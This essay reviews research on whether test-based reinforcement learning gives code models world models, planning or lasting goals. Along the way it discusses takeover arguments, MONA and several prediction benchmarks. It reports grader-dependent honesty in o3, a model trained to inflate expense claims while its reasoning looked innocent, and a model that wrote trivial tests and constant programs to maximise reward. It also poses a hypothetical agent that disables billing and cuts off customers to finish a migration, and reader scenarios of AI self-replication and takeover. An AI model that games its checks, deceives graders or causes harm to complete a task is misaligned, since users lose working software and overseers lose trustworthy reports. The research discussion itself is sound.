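Such a reward can rank programs differently than tests do. Suppose the developers wrote `if x > 0:`. The model could write `if 0 < x:`, which means the same thing, or `if x >= 0:`, which treats zero differently and may be a bug. On these single lines, the tool scores the equivalent version 0.56 and the different one 0.95. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that text similarity below 0.5 tended to be an unreliable guide for training, and that having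 a language model compare the patches' meaning worked better.

Even so, the similarity reward helped a lot. When Wei and colleagues supplied the files that needed changing and allowed one attempt, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model fine-tuned on worked examples from the same source fixed 29.6%. The original model fixed 5.4%, partly because only 12.2% of its answers had the right format. The paper's headline figure of 41.0% is less relevant here because execution also contributed after training, when Wei and colleagues generated 500 patches per problem and ran model-written tests to help choose among them.

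### Differences beyond the solve rate

Solve rates are weak evidence of whether a model plans, but Wei and colleagues also measured something closer to a world model. One of their benchmarks tests whether a model can predict the output of a short program for a given input. The original Llama model got 61.9% right and the model trained on patch similarity got 75.5%, although that training didn't involve running programs or rewarding correct predictions of their output.

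The model fine-tuned on worked examples reached 75.1%, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for the improvement either. Some of the improvement may also come from better-formatted answers. On a mathematics benchmark in the same comparison, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8 when Wei and colleagues graded the format leniently. Still, the result makes it harder to credit execution-based rewards whenever a code model gets better at predicting what programs do.

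In *Satori-SWE* (2025), training with a learned reward model improved performance significantly but led to more syntax errors. Rewarding a textual match with a reference led to fewer syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect, because text that resembles working code usually has valid syntax whether or not it solves the problem. Neither reward depended on running the code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of execution.

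A more useful experiment would train one copy of a model with real tests and another with an imitation of them, then change the surroundings of a task, as in the migration where another program keeps writing to the old column. If the two copies reacted differently, the difference in their rewards would have changed more than their skill. None of the comparisons above checks for this. A perfect imitation would give the same rewards as the real tests, so the researchers would have to look at cases where the two disagree.

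### Goals supplied by the prompt

Even if a code model chooses programs by their predicted results, it may have no preference that lasts beyond the task. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of two common arguments for AI catastrophe, develops this possibility.

The essay starts with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If someone moves the rat six steps away, it will probably walk six steps rather than stop after three. We can predict this by treating the rat as having a goal. The essay attributes such predictions to two properties. A system is internally coherent if its parts push toward the same end in a given context, and behaviourally flexible if it can get around obstacles to that end. A coding agent has both when it finds that a library is missing, installs it, and carries on until the tests pass.

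Neither property requires the end to stay the same from one task to the next. The author reserves the term "consequentialist planning" for models whose preferences are the same in every episode, concern what happens after the episode, and determine what the model does. This is much more demanding than choosing actions by predicted results. Two claims that sound alike show the gap:

- For every episode, there is some outcome that the model pursues.
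- There is some outcome that the model pursues in every episode.

A model that repairs a parser on Monday and a payment form on Tuesday fits the first claim, but its success at both jobs doesn't support the second. A goal from the prompt can also concern events after the episode ends. If a user asks a model to make sure they are on time for a meeting next Thursday, it may set reminders because of their effect on Thursday, yet no longer have that goal when its next task begins.

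The author also gives a reason to expect training to favour goals of this kind. A model with a lasting preference has to work out, on each task, that doing the task will serve that preference, while a model that takes its goal from the prompt earns the same reward without this step. The lasting preference is therefore redundant at best, and if it sometimes competes with getting the reward, training should weaken it.

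The essay reconstructs an objection from remarks by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The objection is that something inside a reliable model must select its outputs by much the same criterion each time. The author agrees but thinks the criterion could be "do the requested task, within certain standards", which stays constant while the outcomes vary. A commenter pointed out that a standard like avoiding harm is itself about the future state of the world, so a model that always applies it seems to have a lasting preference about outcomes. The author replied that the standard might only shape which options the model considers, without the model representing "no harm occurred" as an outcome to bring about. The commenter saw no important difference, and there may be none for predicting the model's behaviour.

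This exchange is especially relevant to code models because test-based training always rewards passing the grader, whatever the prompts ask for. A preference for passing graders could therefore stay the same across tasks, even if on each task it applied only to that task's grade.

### What reward reinforces

A well-known argument against expecting such a preference is that the trained model does not optimize for reward. In policy gradient training, a high reward strengthens whatever computation led to the output, whether or not that computation took reward into account. If a model passes a test because it detected an off-by-one error, the update makes it better at detecting such errors.

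Selection for reward also doesn't single out a desire for reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward. On a well-made programming task, a program that passes the tests also fixes the bug and does what the user asked for. A model could learn to aim at any of these results, or learn only habits that happen to achieve them.

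Language models are trained on text about graders and AI training before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that the updates can strengthen. One part of the argument therefore does not carry over well to them, because it depends on an agent having no such thoughts early in training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to what it believes a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops.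 They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to grow during training, but it stayed comparatively flat and near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one evaluation, for example, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without that tool.

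This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a general concern with graders, which someone expecting only task-specific skills would not have predicted. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases the grader for some further reason, so the result does not show that the model values reward for its own sake. The coding result is also compatible with a concern that ends with each task, because writing a loop to suit one program's grader requires no interest in the next task. The experiment does not separate the effects of execution-based rewards from those of other kinds.

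Outcome rewards can also produce something much simpler than a preference. In an online discussion, a researcher described an informal experiment in which a model filed expense claims. The model was rewarded for getting more money and penalised if its written reasoning explicitly planned to lie about the amount spent. It learned to overclaim consistently while its reasoning looked innocent. According to the researcher, it had learned to look back at the numbers in the prompt as it wrote its answer and inflate them, rather than to hide a plan. The overclaiming continued even when the researcher deleted the reasoning. The researcher also tried and failed to create a case where the behaviour both needed planning and escaped the penalty.

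The experiment illustrates well how behaviour can look planned when it isn't, but it is a weak basis for generalizing. The description includes no figures and few details. Inflating a number requires no foresight, so planning would have helped little. The penalty also applied specifically to visible planning, which must have pushed training toward a shortcut.

### Bounded services

Even if training could produce models with wider goals, developers might not need them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, notes that studies of superintelligence usually assume a rational agent pursuing its goals, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a range of services instead. The reference article *Comprehensive AI Services* explains that agency is an optional capability on this view. Agents are one kind of product that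 AI can provide, and progress in AI does not depend on them.

Much programming work consists of bounded tasks. A request to fix a bug, for example, comes with a codebase, a budget and some way to check the result. A company could combine services that write, test and review code, and automate much of its programming without any service pursuing more than its own task. Test rewards suit such services well because each reward is for a finished piece of work.

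The main difficulty with Drexler's case is that many people would pay for an agent they could tell to make money, with little supervision and no list of tasks, and a set of separate services would not fully replace it. His case is therefore more convincing as an argument that very capable AI doesn't have to consist of open-ended agents than as a forecast that nobody will build them. A single service may also do a lot of planning internally, especially on a long task.

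A reader of *Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguished safe tasks from unsafe ones by how long they last and how they end. In the safe example, an AI has one hour of computing time to produce a structural plan that will pass review. In the unsafe example, it puts up the building and gets a negative reward if the building falls down within ten years. The essay's author agreed that sufficiently long training episodes increase the risk of catastrophe.

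### Harm within one task

An AI whose goal ends with its task can still do damage before then. Another reader of *Two Tales of AI Takeover* asked how long an episode is, and suggested that an AI able to hack could extend it indefinitely. In the reader's example, an AI that cares about nothing after its episode builds a second AI during the episode's first half. The second AI takes over the universe and spends a trillion years working out the best possible end to the first one's episode.

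The same reader gave an example of how a goal from a prompt might last. A page of harmless text with an unlucky typo turns one copy of a model into a paperclip maximizer. That copy breaks into other computers, starts new copies, and gives each of them the same page along with an update on its progress. The weights contain no lasting preference for paperclips, but the goal persists because the model keeps passing on the prompt.

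Both stories assume extraordinary abilities and a goal that nothing else restrains. The essay questioned the second assumption because a model may pursue an outcome only within other standards, as a sprinter can want to win a race without being willing to poison the other runners. Whether a code model has such standards is a separate question from how long its goals last, because a preference that expires in an hour doesn't limit what the model will do during that hour.

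A more ordinary case requires far less ability. Suppose an agent has to run the address migration on the shop's live database, and customers who are checking out keep the table locked. An agent whose only goal is to finish this task might cut off their connections and disable the billing program, which keeps writing to the old column. The migration would then succeed and the agent would have no further goals, but customers would have lost their orders and someone would have to repair the billing system by hand.

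## Whether writing code that passes requires predicting what it does

An agent must foresee this kind of harm to weigh it. Foresight about customers is hard to measure, so researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether a code model can predict what a short program will do when it runs. A model can sometimes write code that passes tests without making such predictions, so training on test results may not select for them.

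### Recall, simulation and execution

Suppose the online shop wants a function that removes blank entries from a list of addresses, and the tests check the list it returns. A model might draft this:

```
def drop_blanks(addresses):
    for a in addresses:
        if a == "":
            addresses.remove(a)
    return addresses
```

Given the list `["", "", "Oak St"]`, the program runs as follows:

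| Line | What happens | `a` | `addresses` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | takes the item at position 0 | `""` | `["", "", "Oak St"]` |
| `if` | true | `""` | `["", "", "Oak St"]` |
| `remove` | deletes the first blank | `""` | `["", "Oak St"]` |
| `for` | takes the item at position 1 | `"Oak St"` | `["", "Oak St"]` |
| `if` | false | `"Oak St"` | `["", "Oak St"]` |
| `for` | finds nothing at position 2 and stops | `"Oak St"` | `["", "Oak St"]` |
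| `return` | returns the list | `"Oak St"` | `["", "Oak St"]` |

One blank is left, because removing the first blank moved the second into position 0, which the loop had already visited. A correct version needs only one line in the body: `return [a for a in addresses if a != ""]`.

A model that has read a lot of Python could recall that line, since it is the usual way to filter a list, without working out what either version returns. Another model could simulate the draft by working through the steps in the table, either in its written reasoning or in its internal activations, then notice the leftover blank and rewrite the function. A coding agent could run the draft, read the output and fix the function.

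All three would submit the same line and earn the same reward, but only the model that simulates has to predict what the draft does. The agent that runs its code needs to recognise a wrong answer and pick an input that exposes the bug, since the draft works on any list without two blanks in a row. So passing the tests is not, by itself, evidence of prediction. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle whether passing requires prediction, because it doesn't cover models that write a whole program in one go.

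### How researchers measure prediction

In the usual test, a model sees a short function and an input, and must state what the function returns. CRUXEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, includes this task as its output version, CRUXEval-O. In its input version, the model must find an input that would produce a given output.

A model can sometimes guess an output without following the program, for instance from the function's name. Some benchmarks therefore include questions about the steps in between. *CoRE* (2026) has an average of 4.1 such questions per problem, covering arithmetic, branches, the history of variables, and boundaries such as the end of a loop. For `drop_blanks`, a good question would be which item the loop takes second.

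### What Meta's Code World Model learned from traces

In September 2025, Meta released Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to predict how code executes. According to *CWM* (2025), the team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded what happened at each line. They also recorded runs of programming contest solutions and of the tests for whole projects.

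Each step of a recorded trace lists the local variables and then the line about to run. Dots replace any value that has not changed since the previous step. A trace of `drop_blanks` would show the full list when the function is called, dots while the list stays the same, and the shorter list after the removal. CWM learned to produce the rest of the trace from the code and the input.

The team also collected 3 million records of AI agents working in 3,150 software projects. Some agents tried to resolve real issues, and others tried to fix bugs the team had planted. The team kept failed attempts because they wanted CWM to learn how a computer responds, not only how to succeed. They trained it to predict both the agent's actions and the computer's responses, but left out half of the responses because they were repetitive.

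CWM became very good at predicting what programs do. It got 94.3% of CRUXEval-O right when it could reason in words first, 87.7% when it wrote out a full trace, and 66.6% when it had to answer immediately. On CRUXEval, about 97% of the variable states in its traces matched the real ones exactly.

The team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data to find out what each kind contributed. None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning.

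| Data added to ordinary training | CRUXEval-O (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 14.6 |
| GitHub pull requests | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces and agent records | 74.5 | 22.1 |

Training on the traces raised output prediction by 29 points but did not help the models fix real bugs. This is fairly strong evidence that a model can get better at predicting what code does without getting better at repairing it. The result is not very surprising, because an agent working on SWE-bench can run the code, and much of its work is finding the right place to edit. Training on the agent records did help with fixing bugs, but those records show both how a computer responds and how an agent goes about a repair, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

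CWM is sometimes an attractive example for people who think that test rewards produce world models, since it has both a world model and a lot of reinforcement learning. But the team taught prediction directly, before reinforcement learning began. What the test rewards could have added is the change between the two stages, which the team measured on CRUXEval-O:

| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
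|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Immediately, in the trace format | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| After writing a full trace | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| After reasoning in words | 83.3 | 94.3 |

CWM got better at predicting outputs only when it reasoned in words. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning improved its long written reasoning, which it could apply to predicting outputs, but barely changed how well it understands code without that reasoning. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the rewards covered mathematics as well as code, a third of the training data repeated material from the previous stage, and the team sampled answers differently before and after reinforcement learning.

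A second result suggests that models can learn to predict what programs do without CWM's special training. The team gave models 230 small programs, half of which would eventually stop running, and asked whether each one would stop. With reasoning, CWM and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both got about 94% right. Without it, CWM got 37% and Qwen3-32B got 49%, neither better than the 50% they would have got by always giving the same answer.

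### Prediction before and after ordinary test rewards

The most direct evidence comes from *CodeRL+* by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CodeRL. They argue that pass-or-fail rewards leave a gap between how code looks to a model and what it does. When they asked models for the final value of each variable in a program, they found that ordinary reinforcement learning had improved the results by only 4%.

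One of their examples is a loop that starts with `num1` at 3 and `ops` at 0. On each pass, it counts the ones in the binary form of `num1` and stops if that count is at most `ops` and `num1` is at least `ops`. Otherwise, it adds 2 to `num1` and 1 to `ops`.

| Time round | `num1` | Binary | Ones | `ops` | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 101 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 7 | 111 | 3 | 2 | No |
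| 4 | 9 | 1001 | 2 | 3 | Yes, returning 3 |

Both the original model and the one trained on test results answered that `num1` was still 3, `ops` was still 0 and the function returned −1. Those would be the values if the loop had never run.

Jiang and colleagues' method, CodeRL+, adds a second task to training. When the model writes a program that fails its tests, the software runs the program on a test input and records the last value of each variable. It then shows the model its own failed program and asks for those values. The reward is

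R = (number of variables predicted correctly) / (number of variables)

The loop example has four variables, and the models were right about only the one that never changes, so the reward would be 0.25. These questions make up 40% of each training batch, and the rest is ordinary programming with a pass-or-fail reward.

Jiang and colleagues also trained models without the extra task to see whether it helps. Comparing these models before and after training shows the effect of ordinary rewards for passing tests. They used GRPO on three models and two other policy gradient methods, PPO and REINFORCE++, on one of them. They measured prediction by asking models for the outputs of functions from LiveCodeBench, and writing by the average share of problems solved on three programming benchmarks.

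| Model and method | Prediction before → after (%) | Writing before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 60.8 → 66.0 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen 7B, PPO | 60.8 → 61.0 | 57.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE++ | 60.8 → 58.7 | 57.8 → 56.2 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 40.7 → 26.9 | 30.9 → 30.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 31.1 → 28.0 | 33.5 → 33.5 |

These five runs are weak evidence either way on whether test rewards teach prediction. Training made the model better at writing programs overall in only one run, which was also the only one where prediction improved noticeably, with a gain of 5 points. Prediction fell sharply in one of the other four, but those runs mostly show that unsuccessful training does not teach prediction, and people who think test rewards teach it would not expect otherwise.

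With the extra task, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.0% on prediction, a gain of 19 points over GRPO, and 63.7% on writing, a gain of 2.8. A variant with questions only about inputs and outputs, not the variables in between, did worse on both.

The Llama model's results fit less well with the view that models write better programs because they predict better. CodeRL+ raised the model's code-writing score from 30.9% to 42.1%, but its prediction score was 40.9%, almost the same as before any training. The extra task may have helped in some way that this benchmark doesn't measure, or it may only have kept the training stable.

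Jiang and colleagues' comparisons with other groups' models also suggest that better prediction need not bring better writing. CodeReasoner, which was trained specifically to predict what code does, scored 78.5% on prediction but 57.7% on writing, about the same as the original Qwen model. OlympicCoder, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions to contest problems, scored 68.5% on prediction, higher than the GRPO model, but only 50.6% on writing, much lower than the GRPO model. These results fit the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues, whose model got better at predicting outputs although its reward never involved running code.

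A cleaner experiment would train a much larger model on test results alone, repeat the run several times, and measure how well the model predicts what code does before and after training, with the same sampling settings. It would measure both immediate answers and answers given after reasoning, because CWM's scores suggest that the two can change independently. A second copy, trained for equally long with a reward that ignores execution, would show how much of any gain came from the tests.

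### Rewarding the steps as well as the output

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as Jiang and colleagues but taught prediction first and programming second. They generated short Python programs, ran them, and turned each run into questions about which line would execute next and what value and type a variable would have. After some initial training on worked examples, the model earned

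R = 2 × ((1 − α) × output + α × steps)

where "output" is 1 if it predicted the program's result and 0 otherwise, "steps" is the share of the other questions it got right, and α was 0.5. A model that predicted the result and 6 of 8 steps would earn 2 × (0.5 + 0.375) = 1.75. With the same steps but the wrong result, it would earn 0.75.

The average score across three sets of prediction tests rose from 60.8% to 80.8%, slightly above that of a Qwen model more than four times the size. A version that Tang and colleagues rewarded only for final answers is more interesting for the question of simulation. They trained it on the same worked examples and asked it for either a program's output or an input that would produce a given output. Its score on CRUXEval-O rose from 61.0% to 83.5%, but on questions about the path that execution takes through a program, it scored 51.4%, compared with 49.7% for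 the original model. Rewarding the steps raised this to 73.0%.

So a model can become very good at naming outputs but remain poor at explaining how the program produces them. Part of this difference may come from practice with a particular kind of question. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high CRUXEval score as proof that a model works through the program's steps. A reward for passing tests is even further removed from those steps than a reward for predicting outputs, because it doesn't score predictions.

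Tang and colleagues then trained several versions on programming problems, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward:

| Training before the test rewards | Average on programming benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.9 |
| Worked examples, then rewards for final answers | 54.9 |
| Worked examples, then rewards for outputs and steps | 57.1 |

The original model scored 51.0%. The versions in the last two rows had the same number of extra examples, so the 2.2-point difference between them probably comes from learning the steps. This supports a modest version of the argument for planners, that being able to follow a program in detail helps a model write working ones. But the team did not report how well the model predicted execution after test rewards alone, so we can't tell from this experiment whether test rewards teach this ability.

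### Whether models use their predictions

A model that can predict a program's output may not do so when it writes code. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) reports results on contest problems whose prompts include a few example tests. On one set of problems, 56% of Qwen3-32B's submissions passed all the example tests. When it had ten tries, at least one submission passed them 79% of the time. A model that reliably simulated its drafts on the example tests, and used the results to choose what to submit, would have caught many of the failures.

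Inaccurate prediction is part of the reason. The released version of CWM, which had already been trained extensively on test results, correctly predicted the output of its own contest programs 57.7% of the time on one set of problems and 68.6% on another. When Maimon and colleagues retrained CWM from an earlier stage, rewarding it both for solving problems and for predicting outputs, these figures rose to 80.2% and 86.5%.

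The researchers then had models write several programs for each problem, predict what each would output on the visible tests, and submit the one with the best predicted results. This solved between 2 and 8 percentage points more problems than submitting a single program. The system as a whole does choose by predicted results, but the researchers built the choosing step, and the results are a few lines of text. The same tests had been in the prompt from the start, so the improvement suggests that the models were not making full use of them while writing.

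Maimon and colleagues also had the model write a program, predict the test outputs, and decide whether to submit or revise. It saw real test outputs during training, as in RLEF, and relied on its own predictions only afterwards. On one set of problems, revising with these predictions raised the share of correct solutions from 57.8% to 63.2%, compared with 65.3% when the model saw real test outputs.

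The same procedure lowered the scores of models without this training. Qwen3-32B fell by 10.6 points on that set and the released CWM by 4.8. The researchers read the attempts and saw that the models struggled to predict outputs and ignored the feedback. Acting on a prediction therefore seems to need its own training, at least in models of this size.

### Looking for program state inside the model

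A model might also predict what its code does without writing the prediction down. Researchers look for such predictions by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that estimates some fact about the program from the model's internal activations.

Language models can learn to predict some of a program's execution from text alone, and probes found evidence of this before test rewards became common. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model only to predict the next token of programs that move around a grid. Their probe could recover intermediate positions that the training text never showed, and it became more accurate as the model trained. They also developed a control to separate what the model represents from what the probe itself learns.

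Any such prediction may be quite selective. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a model performed well at following chains of variable assignments, but the best probe recovered the complete set of variables only 8.9% of the time. Further experiments suggested that the model tracked only the variables it needed for the answer, as a programmer might well do if asked for the final value of one variable.

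To compare training methods, Jiang and colleagues used probes to estimate the runtime values of variables from a model's activations while it wrote code. The errors were smaller at every layer after CodeRL+ than in either the original model or the one trained with GRPO. This kind of comparison is needed to answer the question, but the CodeRL+ model had been rewarded for stating those same values.

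In the study closest to real programming, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 attempts by two coding agents at 1,231 tasks. They trained probes to predict whether the code at each step would pass its tests. Given a random passing state and a random failing state, the best probe ranks them correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes detected whether the agent's edits had broken something that used to work, scoring up to 75% on the same measure.

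Silva and colleagues also report that probes could predict the results of edits up to about 25 steps before the agent made them. The agent may have had foresight, but a probe would score above chance without it. Half of the attempts contained two edits or fewer, and half lasted 52 steps or more, so the code was often unchanged 25 steps later. The agent's activations probably also reflect how hard the task is, and on an easy task the code is likely to pass at any step. The agents had often run tests as well, so some of what the probes detected could be memory of earlier results rather than prediction.

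Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe may be able to read an answer that the rest of the model cannot. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied a simple version of variable lookup, in which a prompt pairs six names with six words and the model must then give one of the words. A fully trained model with 1.4 billion parameters got 271 trials wrong. Pushing its activations toward the answer that a probe had read from them corrected 174 of these, while a push of the same strength in a random direction corrected 21.

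In many of those trials, the right answer was present in a form that could change the output, but the model gave the wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha add that this doesn't show the model normally uses the same direction. For code models, the equivalent experiment would be to change the model's internal prediction of a variable's value while it writes, and check whether it writes a different program.

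### From variables to users

The draft of `drop_blanks` also has an effect outside the function, because it deletes entries from the list it was given, while the one-line version makes a new list and leaves the original alone. A trace of the function would show the list getting shorter, but not that another part of the shop's software is going through the same list to print delivery labels and will now skip a customer.

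Researchers have mostly removed such effects from their experiments. The Meta team left global variables and external side effects out of CWM's traces. When Tang and colleagues tested their model on programs that use outside libraries, they excluded any that involved random numbers, files or databases, so that each program would have one correct output. Maimon and colleagues used only single-file programs.

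Prediction is harder for real programs. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that they often branch on something the model cannot see, such as the state of the machine or the reply from another service, so the model can't work out the next state and has to weigh several possible ones. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge, without running anything, whether a new test would run in a real project, cover more of the code, and catch more planted bugs. The models' average score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and the study excluded projects that were complicated to set up.

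How long the address migration would lock the customer table depends not just on the script but on the number of rows, the database software, and how many people are shopping at the time. To predict it, a model would have to know that these things matter, find them out, and combine them with what the script does. Researchers could test this by asking a model how many checkouts each of several migrations would interrupt, then running the migrations on copies of a busy database. None of these studies collected such predictions from a model, either before or after training on test results.

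## Whether training over many steps rewards planning ahead

Before it runs the address migration, a coding agent could back up the customer table or check which other programs still read the old column. Neither action makes a test pass. They help only in later steps, when the agent can undo a mistake or use what it learned, so an agent that looked ahead would have a reason to take them. But training can make such actions more likely even in an agent that never looks ahead, because the reward at the end of an episode reinforces early actions as well as late ones.

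### How a final reward reaches the first action

When an agent acts at step t, it has already seen the task, its own earlier actions and the computer's responses. Call all of this cₜ and the action aₜ. The action may earn a reward rₜ, which is usually zero until the last step, T. The return from step t adds up the rewards from then on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r_T

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 130 steps away counts for 27% of its value. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the return at every step equals that reward.

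The update then adds up, over all the steps,

Σ (Gₜ − bₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

where bₜ is a baseline, such as the average reward of the group or a learned estimate of the return. Suppose that 70% of the episodes in which the agent first checks for other programs end in a pass, compared with 50% of those in which it doesn't. If half of the sampled episodes begin with the check, the average reward is 0.6. The check then has an average advantage of +0.1 and skipping it has −0.1. Over many episodes, the agent will check more often. The training software needs no account of why the check helps, and the model needn't have one either.

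The value of an early action also depends on what the model does afterward. A backup doesn't help a model that never restores from it. As the model gets better at using backups, episodes that include one pass more often, so training strengthens the habit of making them. Training updates alone can coordinate two steps in this way.

### Learning to use error messages

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama 3.1 models on contest problems with up to three attempts per problem. After each attempt, software ran the program on a few public tests and showed the model what had failed. The episode ended when a program passed the public tests or the attempts ran out. The reward was 1 if the last program passed every test, including private tests the model never saw, and −1 if it failed any. A response without valid code received a penalty of 0.2, and the discount factor γ was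 1. Because some tests were private, the model couldn't succeed by copying expected outputs from the error messages into its program.

The baseline was a second network's estimate of the return before each attempt. Suppose this estimate is −0.4 before the first attempt and −0.6 after the first program fails. If the second program passes, both attempts have a return of 1. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model, the advantage (return minus baseline) is then 1.4 for the first attempt and 1.6 for the second. The update therefore makes the model more likely to write the first program too, even though it failed, because the second one passed.

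The gains were large. The table shows the share of test-set problems the models solved in three separate tries and in three tries with feedback in between.

| Model | Separate tries, before → after (%) | Tries with feedback, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 11.8 → 9.7 | 10.5 → 16.0 |
| 70 billion parameters | 26.2 → 30.3 | 27.4 → 40.1 |

Before training, feedback made little difference, and the models often resubmitted the same program after feedback that it was wrong. The smaller model's independent attempts got slightly worse with training, so its improvement seems to come from revising. When Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller model with three attempts but withheld the feedback, it solved only 10.9% of problems. They also fine-tuned both models to imitate more than 313,000 successful episodes, but neither improved on the test set.

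Gehring and colleagues also gave the trained models unrelated feedback: whenever a program failed, the models saw the result of running a wrong solution to a different problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs, and the shortfall grew with the number of attempts. However, the chance that at least one of ten solutions was right fell only slightly. Apparently, the models still produced a variety of programs, some of them correct, but could no longer direct their repairs at the actual errors.

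This is good evidence that the models use the feedback to react well to errors, but not that they plan. The error message arrives before the model has to act on it, so the model can do well without having predicted anything when it wrote the first program. There was also little to plan for, because the model got feedback after every failed attempt without having to arrange it, and a failed program left the problem unchanged. Gehring and colleagues note that their task involves improving a single solution, and they leave larger tasks that need breaking into parts to later work.

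If the models planned ahead, their first attempts should show it. A model that plans might submit a simple program first because it could learn from the program's failure. After training, the first programs gave fewer wrong answers but exceeded the time limit more often, which could mean that the models were writing a correct but slow program first and leaving speed for later attempts. The change could just as well be a by-product of learning to favour correct answers. Researchers could learn more by telling a model in some episodes that it has one attempt and in others that it has three, then comparing the first programs.

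### Writing tests and then having to pass them

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the first action changes what comes later. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. The reward was the fraction of the model's own tests that the program passed. The setup stands in for future work that developers can't check themselves, where they might rely on an AI to help define success.

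The tests also earned a reward. A fixed copy of the same model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the problem. This score had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward. Programs also lost 0.002 per character, typically 0.2 to 1.0 in total.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the model tried during training. The prompts also told it not to write out any reasoning.

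In ordinary training, the program's reward counted toward both steps. After 300 to 400 updates, the model was writing better programs, but its tests were already rather narrow. For a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string, all ten inputs were single words or an empty string. After about 500 updates, it typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only that `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` comes back as `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, and then wrote:

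```
def test_function(A):
    return A
```

This program passes all ten tests and is shorter than one that sorts. Later still, the model settled on programs that return a constant. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on held-out tests.

Suppose, for example, that the model can write strict tests, which its programs later pass 60% of the time, or weak tests, which they pass 95% of the time. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The judge slightly prefers the strict tests, and its score has a weight of 0.1, as in the experiment.

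| | Strict tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Judge's score × 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Average reward for the program | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.69 | 1.02 |

If the model writes weak and strict tests equally often, the average total is 0.855. Weak tests then have an advantage of about +0.17 and strict tests about −0.17, so training favours weak tests even though the judge scores strict ones higher. Even a judge that gave strict tests 1 and weak tests 0 would add only 0.1 to the strict tests' total, while the program's reward is 0.35 higher for weak tests. With the scores in the table, the judge's weight would have to exceed 1.75 for strict tests to have the higher total.

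The incentive depends on the model's skill. If its programs passed strict tests 94% of the time, the difference would shrink to 0.01, and the judge's preference would outweigh it. But a model that has started to write weak tests gets little practice with strict ones, so it may never become that skilled.

### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary training looks for actions that maximise the expected sum of present and future rewards. MONA looks for actions that maximise

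rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. For the tests, the judge's score played this part. Both training methods used the same scores, and the only difference was whether the program's reward also counted toward the tests.

In the invented example, strict tests are now ahead, 0.09 to 0.07. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and solved the sorting problem by sorting. Its measured reward was lower than under ordinary training, but its programs did better on held-out tests. The difference appeared across ten runs of each method.

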